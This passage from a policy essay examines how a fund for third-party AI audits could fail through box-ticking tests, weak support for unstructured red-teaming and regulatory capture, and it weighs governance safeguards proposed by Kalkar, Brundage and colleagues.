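Official tests can turn into box-ticking, with companies learning to satisfy the test without becoming safer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. Even an independent tester will get poor results from a poor test, and the same organisation's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to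 build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

Brundage and colleagues would keep an audit's aims fixed but let its methods change, and they want unstructured red-teaming to continue alongside standard tests. However, a fund that pays for completed stages may find it easier to reward a finished checklist than three weeks of unsuccessful attacks. To support unstructured red-teaming, it would have to pay testers for a serious search even when they found nothing, and inspect their records to confirm the search took place.

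Capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to oversee it, may be the hardest problem. If one evaluator becomes too friendly with a company, others can contradict it, but a captured fund could send friendly evaluators to every company. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Rules that leading companies help to write can also burden smaller rivals, who may struggle to pay for frequent audits. Kalkar and colleagues favour fees that rise with a company's size, which would reduce that burden.

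Kalkar and colleagues would keep both companies and IVOs out of the fund's governance, have an independent auditor review its accounts every year, and have a publicly accountable body approve its budget. Brundage and colleagues want many members of the oversight body's board to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. These precautions are sensible, but Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the people who understand the work often know each other and think alike. A board of outsiders might depend heavily on those same experts for advice.

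The fund should therefore not be the only source of tests. METR and others could keep their own funding, and academics could keep testing released models without anyone's permission. If they repeatedly found serious flaws that the fund's testers had missed, the public would have good reason to ask how the fund was choosing its testers.
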